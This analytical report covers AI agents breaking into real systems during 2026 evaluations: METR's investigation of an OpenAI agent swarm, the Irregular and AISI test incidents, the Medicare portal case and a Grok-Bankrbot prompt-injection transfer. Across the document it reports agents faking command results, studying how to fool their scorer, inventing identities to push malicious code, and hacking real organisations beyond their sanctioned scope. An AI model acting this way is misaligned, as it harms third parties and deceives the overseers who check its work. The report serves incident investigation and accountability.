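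METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. METR would establish which models took part, what their instructions were, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh question, whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour.

METR used about 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. It found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research prototype and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR could not rule out a small contribution from other models. Hugging Face would have struggled to work out this split from its own logs because agents on both models used the same credentials and techniques.

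According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the figure of 700 replaced an earlier belief that there had been "one or two agents". This looks like a confusion between models and agents, because OpenAI had named two models in July and Hugging Face had described a swarm before that.

The reasoning records also changed the account of the agents' motive. OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke in to obtain test solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the program that would score their work. METR cites an estimate that 30–40% of ExploitGym's targets cannot be broken into in the way the task demands. Agents with impossible tasks had already found a way to generate the required answer. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had got it, so they looked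 for clues about how to fool the scorer. Hugging Face would see much the same activity whether the agents were stealing answers or studying the scorer.

METR could also see who had directed whom. One agent with a name beginning "PHASEONE" sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Although the investigators had the full text of the messages, they thought until their third visit that "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project rather than an agent.

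#### How far the logs can be trusted

Some of the agents were trying to falsify the evidence, and METR found faked command results in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small and obvious tests, but METR acknowledges that it could have missed more sophisticated fakes. Most transcripts were also missing a little activity, and METR had to reconstruct the time of each action because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times.

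There was too much text for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These analysts made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analyst's summary did not make the deception clear. METR did not catch its analysts lying, but was not confident that it would have. These problems should have little effect on which actions are attributed to which model, because the transcripts came sorted by model. They are more likely to affect the account of the agents' motives, which depends on the passages the analysts chose to show.

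METR found a way to test whether OpenAI had supplied enough transcripts. On the first two visits it had about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR objected that the set was incomplete, and for the third visit OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for any use of the message board. The investigators then took 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board. Other investigators could copy this check. However, OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check would not reveal activity missing from both.

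### What OpenAI kept outside the investigation

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the first date because a model first gained administrator access to the package store that day, and the last because it was the day of the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face. METR's scope excluded the message boards that agents had built during training in May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and whether agents had used the same board to attack anyone else. It also excluded safeguards and OpenAI's handling of the incident.

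OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. It limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning and cut some context about how it had trained and used the research prototype. METR states that, apart from the redactions it marks, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. It also admits that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting and editing. METR stands by its conclusions, and disclosing this influence helps readers weigh the report, but they can't tell which sentences it changed.

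The start date came into dispute on 4 September, when Von Arx and colleagues revealed the wiki activity. In the post *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that most of that activity had ended on 22 June, four days before METR's period began, and that OpenAI's own report had left it out. He also said the company should have disclosed the activity in its reply to a letter from Congress on 31 August, and he called its silence a cover-up.

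The evidence that OpenAI knew about the wiki in June is fairly good, given the visits to it from OpenAI's addresses just before the agents stopped. There is less evidence about why the company kept quiet. It had a technical reason for the start date, and Von Arx and colleagues themselves thought the wiki agents were probably a different group, which a report on one intrusion would not need to describe.

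Mowshowitz argues that the wiki was an important missing piece, in part because it proved that agents with harmless tasks could behave this way. But OpenAI's August report had already described agents building a message board in May while working on a spreadsheet and a search for a protein file. Readers could not learn from the August reports that agents had also been writing to a stranger's website by the thousand.

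In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Von Arx doubts that the attack on Hugging Face would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki activity. That is hard to judge. OpenAI's responders knew about a message board on 27 June and let the test continue, so knowledge inside the company was not enough to prevent the attack, though public pressure might have been.

In July, METR had proposed a broader inquiry, in which companies would log incidents routinely and open the most serious to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR says the August work did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern, although the proposal had included both questions. In a comment on a reposted copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, one reader went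 further and asked for access, required by law if necessary, like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. An investigator with such powers could have chosen a different start date.

The conflict of interest makes some of a company's statements about itself more doubtful than others. OpenAI's admission went against its interests, but the company stood to gain from its assurances about the extent of the problem, and outsiders could not check those. On 28 July it said that its review to date had found no other activity of similar severity or scale. It later said that in mid-August it had discovered an intrusion into Australian government systems. The July statement may well have been true when OpenAI made it, but the review was unfinished.

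### The evaluations run with Irregular

The Hugging Face case led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. The six runs made up three incidents and affected three organisations. All took place in, or in connection with, a test environment belonging to Irregular, a security-testing company. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything, so without the logs these incidents might never have been discovered.

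The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Claude could reach the internet.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data.
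- In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python language. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company that Claude had not known existed, and Claude used the credentials it obtained there to go further.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

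Three more accounts followed. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had also exploited a real website during a test at Irregular. The next day a Meta spokesperson confirmed a case in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes from press reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Irregular gave its own version in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The four accounts divide the causes differently.

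| Account | The model | The test environment | The contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real target; Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour | Internet access was open while the prompt said otherwise | A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular; both could have checked more |
| OpenAI | It mistook a real site for part of the test | A misconfiguration opened the internet; the target's name matched a real domain | The environment was Irregular's; no statement of who made the error |
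| Meta, quoted by Willison | It exploited a weakness in another company's systems | Internet access was open by accident | "A misconfiguration by Irregular" |
| Irregular | Nothing notable about any particular model | Internet access was on; a fictional name matched a real domain | Human oversight in choosing the name; setup needs clearer communication |

Of the four accounts, only Meta's attributes the misconfiguration to Irregular alone. Meta named the contractor but not its own model. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) identifies the model, citing a report in The Information. Anthropic's word "misunderstanding" suggests that the two sides may have had different ideas of how the test should run. Such a mismatch is plausible because Irregular says that some of its tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. The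 written specification for the tests would probably show whether Irregular departed from what its customers ordered, but none of the accounts includes it.

After Irregular was named, its customers still faced questions. On 7 August the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask whether Meta's own containment and monitoring were adequate, and who had authorised a test with reduced safeguards. Her questions were about who was answerable, and a customer can be answerable for a test that a contractor set up badly.

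It is also unclear who the operator was. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* states that Irregular operated the environments in the Anthropic and Meta cases and in the separate OpenAI case. But Anthropic wrote the prompt for its tests, had the transcripts and could halt the evaluations itself, so in its case, at least, the two companies seem to have shared the role.

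#### Which episodes shared a cause

The Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosures all involved unintended internet access. The unlucky choice of name explains fewer incidents. It explains Anthropic's Opus 4.7 runs and OpenAI's case, and an Irregular spokesperson told ComplexDiscovery that Meta's incident arose from the same issue Anthropic had disclosed.

Irregular's own account goes further, saying that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario" and that the later disclosures were not materially separate incidents. But Anthropic says that each of its three incidents came from a different scenario. The two statements are compatible if Irregular meant only the clash of names, and it does say that it will concentrate on that incident. Still, someone who read only Irregular's summary would not learn about the PyPI package or the company that the research model attacked.

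The number of victims is uncertain for the same reason. Anthropic reported three affected organisations, and OpenAI and Meta reported one each. Irregular says that different models targeted the same real domain, so these five reports may cover as few as three organisations.

Google made its own disclosure in September, after Irregular had published its account, so Irregular's statement about a single shared cause can't establish whether Google's case belongs with the others.

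The Hugging Face attack had a different cause. OpenAI had closed off direct internet access, and its models got out through a previously unknown flaw, whereas Claude went through a connection that was already open. The two cases also involved different networks and operators, although both began with a hacking exercise.

### The misconfiguration and the model's conduct

"The contractor misconfigured the test" and "the model continued after signs that the target was real" explain different parts of an incident, though they can sound like rival explanations. An investigator who wants to know how a model in a sealed exercise could reach a real company should look at the network. But the network was open to both the model that stopped and the one that continued, so it cannot explain why they behaved differently.

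The open connection was a but-for cause of all the damage, and the models' decision to continue after recognising a real target was a but-for cause of part of it. If Irregular and Anthropic had closed the connection, none of the six runs would have harmed anyone. If they had left it open but every model had stopped as soon as it recognised a real target, some of the harm would still have occurred, because the research model had already broken into an application by the time it realised. In the Opus 4.7 runs, stopping at that point would have prevented everything that followed.

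Anthropic could identify that moment only because it had the reasoning records. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real, though in two it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. A log of actions would show that both models carried on, but not that Opus 4.7 had recognised the system was real while Mythos 5 had talked itself out of that conclusion.

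Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software and setup around the model. This fairly describes how the incidents began, and the false prompt made the models' confusion understandable. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after all four moments of recognition. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells the models. However, it says it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its own, so it is not using the distinction to blame Irregular.

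Anthropic also observes that its newest model behaved best, but warns against reading much into this because the models faced different scenarios and nobody designed the incidents as a comparison. The company said it was discussing a review with METR that would include all the transcripts. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still described METR's review as planned.

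### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests other organisations' models. In late July, its agents targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Ten runs included a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The operator was clearly AISI rather than either model's developer. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

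The count of 17 to two exaggerates the difference between the models. Mythos 5's 17 actions came from nine runs, and both of GPT-5.6 Sol's came from one. AISI ran Mythos 5 43 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 35 times, so the behaviour appeared in about 21% of Mythos 5 runs and 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol runs. These percentages should still be read with caution because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind.

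Some of that reuse crossed from one developer's model to another's. In its statement of 4 August, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view. If the earlier agent had not exposed the token, Sol could not have acted in the same way. An investigation of each run or each developer's model in isolation would miss this connection.

AISI lists its own decisions among the causes. It had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. It had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, and it did not use purpose-built monitoring during the runs. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going outside its limits. But AISI notes that agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompt cannot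 explain all the misbehavior.

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, and some still went beyond what their operator had intended. This is useful evidence about the Irregular cases because it shows that this kind of behaviour can occur without an accidental connection. AISI's models and tasks were different, though, so its figures cannot show what Claude would have done at Irregular with an accurate prompt.

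AISI was also investigating itself, and although it had no product to protect, it had a reputation. It published the faults in its setup alongside the counts for each model, and said it intended to bring in METR.

### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI's agents entered Australian government systems, including the Medicare statistics portal. The government said the agent there had opened both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). A summary in the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* adds that the agent had been researching public spending on medicines, got past repeated blocks, and wrote files to an internal server. Officials knew of no access to personal Medicare information.

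OpenAI's account does not conflict with this on the main facts. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company told the agency that one of its models had made the server run instructions through a public reporting page, without a private account or password. This is compatible with the government's word "hacked", since breaking in does not require stealing a password. The account leaves the model unnamed, although the operator is not in dispute.

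The argument was mostly about how long OpenAI took to report the access, which happened on 18 June. OpenAI reported it on 10 September, 84 days later, in an email to a public inbox. The Australian prime minister complained that this was "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

OpenAI says that it discovered the activity in mid-August, while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident. If so, the 84 days consist of roughly eight weeks in which its monitoring failed to detect the activity and nearly four weeks in which it knew but chose not to tell the victim. OpenAI says it waited because it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Only OpenAI's internal records could confirm the mid-August date, which greatly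 affects how much blame the company deserves.

The government was slow as well. Staff read the email on 11 September and informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, on 15 September. The agency that runs the portal did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and texts to document the government's delays. OpenAI is responsible for the time before 10 September, but not for the twelve days that passed before the agency contacted it.

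## How news reports name the responsible party

Most people will know these incidents only from a headline and perhaps a first paragraph. An editor has about ten words to say who did what to whom, and the easiest details to cut are the operator, the contractor and the researchers' doubts.

Thirteen headlines about the RubyGems attack, Transluce's two September reports and the evaluations at Irregular show how attribution errors arise. They can't show how often these errors occur, because they are not a random sample and two belong to the same Reuters story.

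### The RubyGems finding

Kitts and colleagues left their "we believe" out of the title, so the wording was already strong before any journalist used it. Muncaster's (2026) *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* was just as definite. OpenAI had admitted the agents were its own by the time that story appeared on 14 September, so naming the company was fair.

The summary line, "Researchers confirm that OpenAI agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages", is more misleading. The researchers inferred this from public packages, and OpenAI confirmed it. A reader who misses the difference may think outsiders can determine who was running an agent from package names, and will probably trust the next such report too much.

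The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) credits the claim to the researchers in its first sentence, then lists their clues so that readers can judge them. Deutscher's *Researchers link another hacking campaign to OpenAI agents* (2026) also starts cautiously, with agents "tied to" OpenAI that "reportedly" hacked RubyGems. Later, the article calls them OpenAI's agents without qualification. That is fine for acts the company had admitted, such as using RubyGems as a makeshift web browser. But Deutscher also states as fact that OpenAI's agents discovered an unknown flaw in RubyGems, which the researchers had claimed and OpenAI had not acknowledged. The article should have qualified that claim instead of the operator's identity.

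All three openings also left out the researchers' word "internal", which had identified OpenAI as the operator as well as the developer. A few words are enough to identify the operator. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026), a story about other websites, begins with "AI agents deployed by OpenAI".

### Transluce's first report

Cable and colleagues described three attempts to hack providers of public data and linked two of them to OpenAI. Kovacs's (2026) headline, *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*, does not separate those two from the third. The summary line is better because it attributes the probing to "rogue AI agents" and mentions OpenAI only in connection with the intrusion Australia had announced.

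Nolan kept the distinction between the stronger evidence from March onwards and the weaker evidence from November 2025. Other details changed on the way into the story:

- The University of New Mexico's library appears among the targets of OpenAI's agents, although Cable and colleagues had not linked that attempt to the company.
- The story connects the other two attempts to the swarm that attacked Hugging Face. Cable and colleagues had connected them to the wiki swarm, so Nolan probably has the right company but the wrong incident.
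- The story moves the possible hacking back to March. The March records show an agent trying to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics by increasingly elaborate means, whereas the three hacking attempts took place in May and June.

These errors are easy to overlook because they all sound plausible. Once a company has admitted to several incidents, few readers will ask whether it was responsible for another.

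### Transluce's second report

None of the six headlines on the Canadian requests named a company, which was right, because Cable and colleagues had declined to attribute those requests with confidence. BNN Bloomberg's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026) also credited the claim to its source, and its summary line added that Canada saw no sign of a compromise. The Winnipeg Free Press's *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026) was similar but referred to a single "agent", although nobody outside knows how many there were.

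Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites*, identified the actor correctly but described the act slightly inaccurately. The headline applied "aggressively" to the hacking attempts, whereas Cable and colleagues had used "aggressive" for tactics "short of hacking" and called the hacking attempts rudimentary.

OpenAI's name reappeared in the summary lines. In the report, the disclaimer about OpenAI is in the same sentence as a remark that the tactics were consistent with activity that Cable and colleagues had attributed to the company. The Jerusalem Post's *AI agents targeted Canadian government website in failed hack attempt* quotes the whole sentence. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Agents Tried To Hack A Canadian Government Website, Research Firm Says* (2026), which carried the same Reuters story as BNN Bloomberg, quotes only the second half. The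 quoted words are accurate, but omitting the disclaimer turns a refusal to attribute the attempts into something close to an attribution.

Nichols (2026) shortened the sentence further, to "OpenAI-style attempts", in *"No indication" AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt*. Calling common tactics a company's style makes them sound distinctive to that company.

Coverage of US government sites a few days earlier shows the opposite pattern. Reporters could safely name OpenAI because the company had made its own disclosure, but they disagreed about what its agents had done. Education Week wrote that the agents "probed" sites (*OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies*, 2026), CBS News wrote that they "accessed" data (*OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*, 2026), and Moon wrote that they "infiltrated" the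 sites (*OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites*, 2026).

Cable and colleagues found no case in their data of agents accessing non-public information. OpenAI's private records could show more, but "infiltrated" suggests a break-in, and most readers would not guess that it might refer to accessing public statistics.

*OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) has an unhedged headline, but its web address contains the words "may have gone after". Web addresses often preserve an earlier headline, so an update perhaps removed the "may". That change would be an improvement if the reporter had since learned more, but an error if it was made only to shorten the headline.

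### The Irregular evaluations

On 31 July Infosecurity Magazine ran the headline "Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies". In its headline on the later case, SiliconANGLE reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked an external organization during a cybersecurity test. Both headlines name the developer and the model but not Irregular.

Leaving Irregular out of a headline is defensible, since few readers have heard of the contractor and Anthropic at least shared the role of operator. But someone who saw both headlines would conclude that two companies had suffered unrelated failures, because neither headline mentions the contractor the cases had in common.

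"Escaped" is worse, because it misidentifies the step that went wrong. The internet connection was already open, so Claude did not break out of anything.

| Coverage | Named in the headline | Operator or contractor | What happened to the doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RubyGems** | | | |
| Muncaster | OpenAI | Ambiguous | Absent from the headline; "apparently" in the text |
| The Hacker News | OpenAI | Ambiguous | "Linked to"; claim credited to the researchers |
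| Deutscher | OpenAI | Ambiguous | "Link" and "reportedly", mostly dropped later |
| **Transluce, 23 September** | | | |
| Kovacs | OpenAI | Ambiguous | Absent from the headline |
| Nolan | OpenAI | Ambiguous | Kept for recent activity, lost for New Mexico |
| **Transluce, 30 September (Canada)** | | | |
| BNN Bloomberg | "AI agents" | Unknown | Claim credited to the research firm |
| Deccan Chronicle | "AI agents" | Unknown | Disclaimer cut from the summary |
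| The Jerusalem Post | "AI agents" | Unknown | Disclaimer quoted in full |
| Nichols | "AI agents" | Unknown | Reduced to "OpenAI-style" |
| Winnipeg Free Press | "AI agent" | Unknown | Claim credited to the research group |
| Fadilpašić | "AI agents" | Unknown | No source credited in the headline |
| **Irregular** | | | |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Anthropic, Claude | Contractor absent | Disclosure credited to Anthropic |
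| SiliconANGLE | Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Contractor absent | None in the headline |

### The cryptocurrency exchange

One claim from September remains unresolved. Nolan reported that the most recent activity Transluce had found "seemed to involve" unsuccessful attempts to hack into a cryptocurrency exchange and trade there. The story's browser title is more specific about who was responsible, stating that OpenAI's agents "may have attacked crypto exchange in September".

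The evidence for OpenAI's involvement looks thin. Cable and colleagues count three hacking attempts in their summary, all from May and June. They describe the activity up to 16 September only as similar, and they name no company when they conclude that "agents" may still be using the scanning service. Nolan then raises the possibility that OpenAI had failed to contain its own agents. That is a reasonable question to put to the company, which had not responded when the story appeared.

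Neither OpenAI nor Transluce seems to have confirmed or corrected the claim since. Transluce's list of investigations had no entry for it on 11 November.

A later story could easily be mistaken for confirmation of the earlier one. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) covers an incident that OpenAI itself disclosed in October. An internal research model was assigned to update a crypto trading app and needed to pay fees to test it. After failing to get free tokens, it used someone's wallet without permission. But this happened on 26 June, on a test network whose tokens have little real-world value, and it involved a wallet rather than an exchange. Readers who remember "OpenAI", "rogue" and "crypto" from both headlines will probably think the two stories describe the same incident.

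### The dispute over "rogue"

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues object that the word "rogue" helps a company avoid responsibility, and their objection is stronger than it may seem. A rogue employee is one who breaks the employer's rules, so "rogue agent" suggests that the company had adequate rules and the agent broke them. A story about a machine that went rogue has no obvious place for OpenAI's decision to let its test continue or for the open connection at Irregular.

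The word "rogue" can make the operator look like the victim. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) presents OpenAI as the injured party, and only "its own" suggests that OpenAI was also running the agents.

The argument for using "rogue" is that it tells readers something true and important. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (2026) uses it for agents that do things "no human has instructed", which does seem to be what happened. Cable and colleagues stress that the agents they studied had ordinary research tasks unrelated to hacking. A headline that said only "OpenAI hacks government website" would suggest that the company had ordered the attack, which is a more serious accusation and, on the evidence, a false one. The distinction also affects whether the company needs prosecuting for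 ordering an attack or needs better controls on agents that attacked without orders.

Defenders of the word "rogue" can also point out that it does not have to leave the company out, since most of these headlines put OpenAI's name right beside it. People at the company also use the word in ways that are not reassuring. ChatGPT Is Eating the World quotes Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, as writing that it "isn't obvious how many rogue AIs there are today".

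Critics and defenders of the word "rogue" are mostly talking about different levels of attribution. "Rogue" means that nobody instructed the agent. It doesn't identify who was running the agent or who should have stopped it, so a writer who uses the word has to name the operator and any known failures of oversight separately. Critics are right that headlines often omit this information, but deleting "rogue" would not supply it.

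A better reason to avoid the word "rogue" is that it covers too much. Reuters used it in a headline, then explained in the story that the behaviour "did not amount to hacking". Grigera Naón applies it to an agent that spent nearly worthless tokens, and other reporters apply it to break-ins. Even in the Irregular tests, it fits Opus 4.7, which recognised a real target, better than Mythos 5, which had reasoned itself out of that conclusion.

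AISI called its agents' actions "unsanctioned", a weaker claim that means only that the operator had not approved them. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) suggests "genie behavior" instead, presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want. That phrase at least implies that someone made a request.

### How people divide blame

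Critics of the word "rogue" fear that a machine will be blamed for a company's failures. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named an older problem, in which a person is blamed for the failures of a machine. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human in a highly automated system can protect the technology in the same way, by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little control over. Elish's examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which public attention focused more on the mistakes of operators and pilots than on the systems they had to work with.

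The 2026 incidents involved few such people, because nobody was at the controls. The closest were perhaps the on-call staff at OpenAI who advised against stopping the test, but headline writers did not blame them. Meta's statement that the misconfiguration was Irregular's is similar, with a contractor in place of the pilot. But Irregular had more control over its test environment than Elish's operators had over their machines.

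Experiments give some support to both worries. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made errors, participants blamed the machine less. This is roughly what Elish would predict, though the finding applies only where a human was sharing control.

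Bigman, Wilson and colleagues studied a situation closer to the agent cases, in which an organisation hands a job to a machine. Across the eight studies in *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (2023), people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women in hiring than when a human did. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. If this carries over to agents, people may hold a company less responsible for what its agent does than for what an employee does. However, the studies compared an algorithm with a person, so they are evidence about the effect of automation, not the effect of calling a system "rogue".

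The nearest evidence on the effect of wording comes from a study of AI-generated art. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein, Levine and colleagues varied whether they described an AI system as a tool or as an agent. The description changed how human-like people thought the system was, and how they divided credit and responsibility among those involved in making the picture. The phrase "rogue agent" seems likely to have some similar effect, but credit for a painting may work differently from blame for a break-in, and a reader could also blame a company more for letting its agent go rogue. Researchers could test this quite cheaply by giving people the same account of an incident under two headlines, only one of which uses the phrase.

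## How incident databases record shared incidents

News stories are also the source material for public incident databases, which researchers and officials use to count AI incidents and see who was involved. Human editors write the entries in the AI Incident Database, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models for most of that work. How each database separates one incident from the next can change a company's total without any change in what its models did.

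### From news story to entry

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines a report as a source, such as a news story or a company's post, and an incident as the editors' own short account of an event. Many reports can support one incident. If a regulator opens an inquiry into a crash, the editors add the notice to the existing entry instead of creating a new one.

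Editors then fill in four fields. Marta's misdirected payment shows what would go in each.

| Field | What belongs there | Marta's case |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged developer | Whoever built, trained or supplied the AI technology | Developers A and B |
| Alleged deployer | Whoever selected, ran, authorised or intentionally used the system | The assistant company and the payment company, perhaps also Marta |
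| Harmed or nearly harmed parties | People, organisations or interests that suffered | Marta |
| Implicated systems | Products, models, platforms and other technology involved | Both models, both agents and the bank's transfer tool |

Unlike a headline, the form has room for every party. But it has no separate field for recording that Developer A's model accepted the false account number and Developer B's model sent the money. Reporters must fit the order of events and the step that went wrong into a description of about 500 characters.

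"Deployer" is also broader here than "operator", because it includes ordinary users and attackers. One person can be both deployer and victim, as the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page shows for Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta whose own agent reportedly tried to delete Yue's emails.

An event qualifies as an incident only if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system (a rough but-for test). Atherton and McGregor stress that an implicated system need not be the main cause, and that an entry does not prove a technical defect or anyone's legal fault. Someone who sees only a company's incident total is unlikely to know this.

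Many of the titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". Under the guide, editors should use such words for unproven claims and state an event directly once the company has admitted it. Yet "reportedly" appears in the title about Claude Opus 4.7's breach, which Anthropic disclosed. It also appears in the title about the RubyGems flood, where OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own but did not accept everything the researchers claimed. Some titles may be older than the guide's current version, dated 1 October. Either way, "reportedly" is so common that readers can't use it to tell an admission from an accusation.

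The rules for missing names are better. Editors must not infer a developer from a system's style or from the popularity of a company's models. If the company is unknown, editors can enter a role, such as "scammers", or leave the name out. Under these rules, an editor would not list OpenAI for the requests to Library and Archives Canada, because the researchers who found the requests had declined to attribute them.

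Deciding whether to merge or split incidents takes more judgment. Editors can file a new event as a "variant" of an old one if the system is the same and the causes and harms are similar. They can treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, but should usually separate cases with distinct victims, dates or mechanisms if the sources document each one. A campaign and one of its parts may each have an entry. These rules make sense for helping people find cases, but they are less reliable for counting them, because the number of entries depends partly on how much detail someone has published.

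No set of rules would remove all the uncertainty. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that editors often cannot know whether the harm would have occurred without the AI system. They expect gaps even if the law required companies to report, because the relevant logs may never have existed or may have been destroyed. One taxonomy attached to the database marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential", but annotators had applied it to only 188 incidents. The developer and deployer fields have no such labels. An editor can explain a doubtful name in a note, but someone counting names may never read it.

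### The OECD's unit of counting

The OECD's monitor starts with a commercial news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into "events". According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models then label each event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. If the articles in an event suggest different labels, the monitor uses the most common one. A model writes the title and summary from three articles, which the system selects by outlet ranking. The same model then compares the result with the most similar existing entries and determines whether to combine them.

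Each incident the monitor counts is therefore close to a burst of news coverage. The monitor gathers articles for four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". Corrections to attribution often take longer than four days. OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face came five days after Hugging Face's first account, and METR's findings came more than a month after that. Since the model writes the summary when the entry first appears, an early mistake may stay in place while the correction becomes a second incident.

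Human editors can revise entries, but they don't always do so. The AI Incident Database still lists an "Unidentified pre-release OpenAI model" for the Hugging Face intrusion, although OpenAI said within a week that it never intended to release that model. The same entry correctly lists OpenAI as developer, deployer and harmed party, since the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems.

### Grok, Bankr and a $200,000 transfer

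Incident 1556 involves a short chain of AI agents. xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers people on the social network X. Bankr is a cryptocurrency service whose bot, Bankrbot, makes trades and transfers that people request in public posts. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and Grok's account had one.

In early May 2026 an X user posted a message in Morse code, which Grok translated. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that Grok's public reply contained a plain instruction addressed to Bankrbot, which treated it as a valid order and sent 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to one the attacker controlled. The tokens were worth between $150,000 and $200,000. A Bankr developer later said that 80% of the funds had been returned.

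The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* lists xAI and Bankr as developers, Bankr and the X user as deployers, and token holders and wallet owners as harmed parties. It also lists eleven implicated systems, including Grok, Bankrbot, X and Base, the blockchain network on which the transfer took place.

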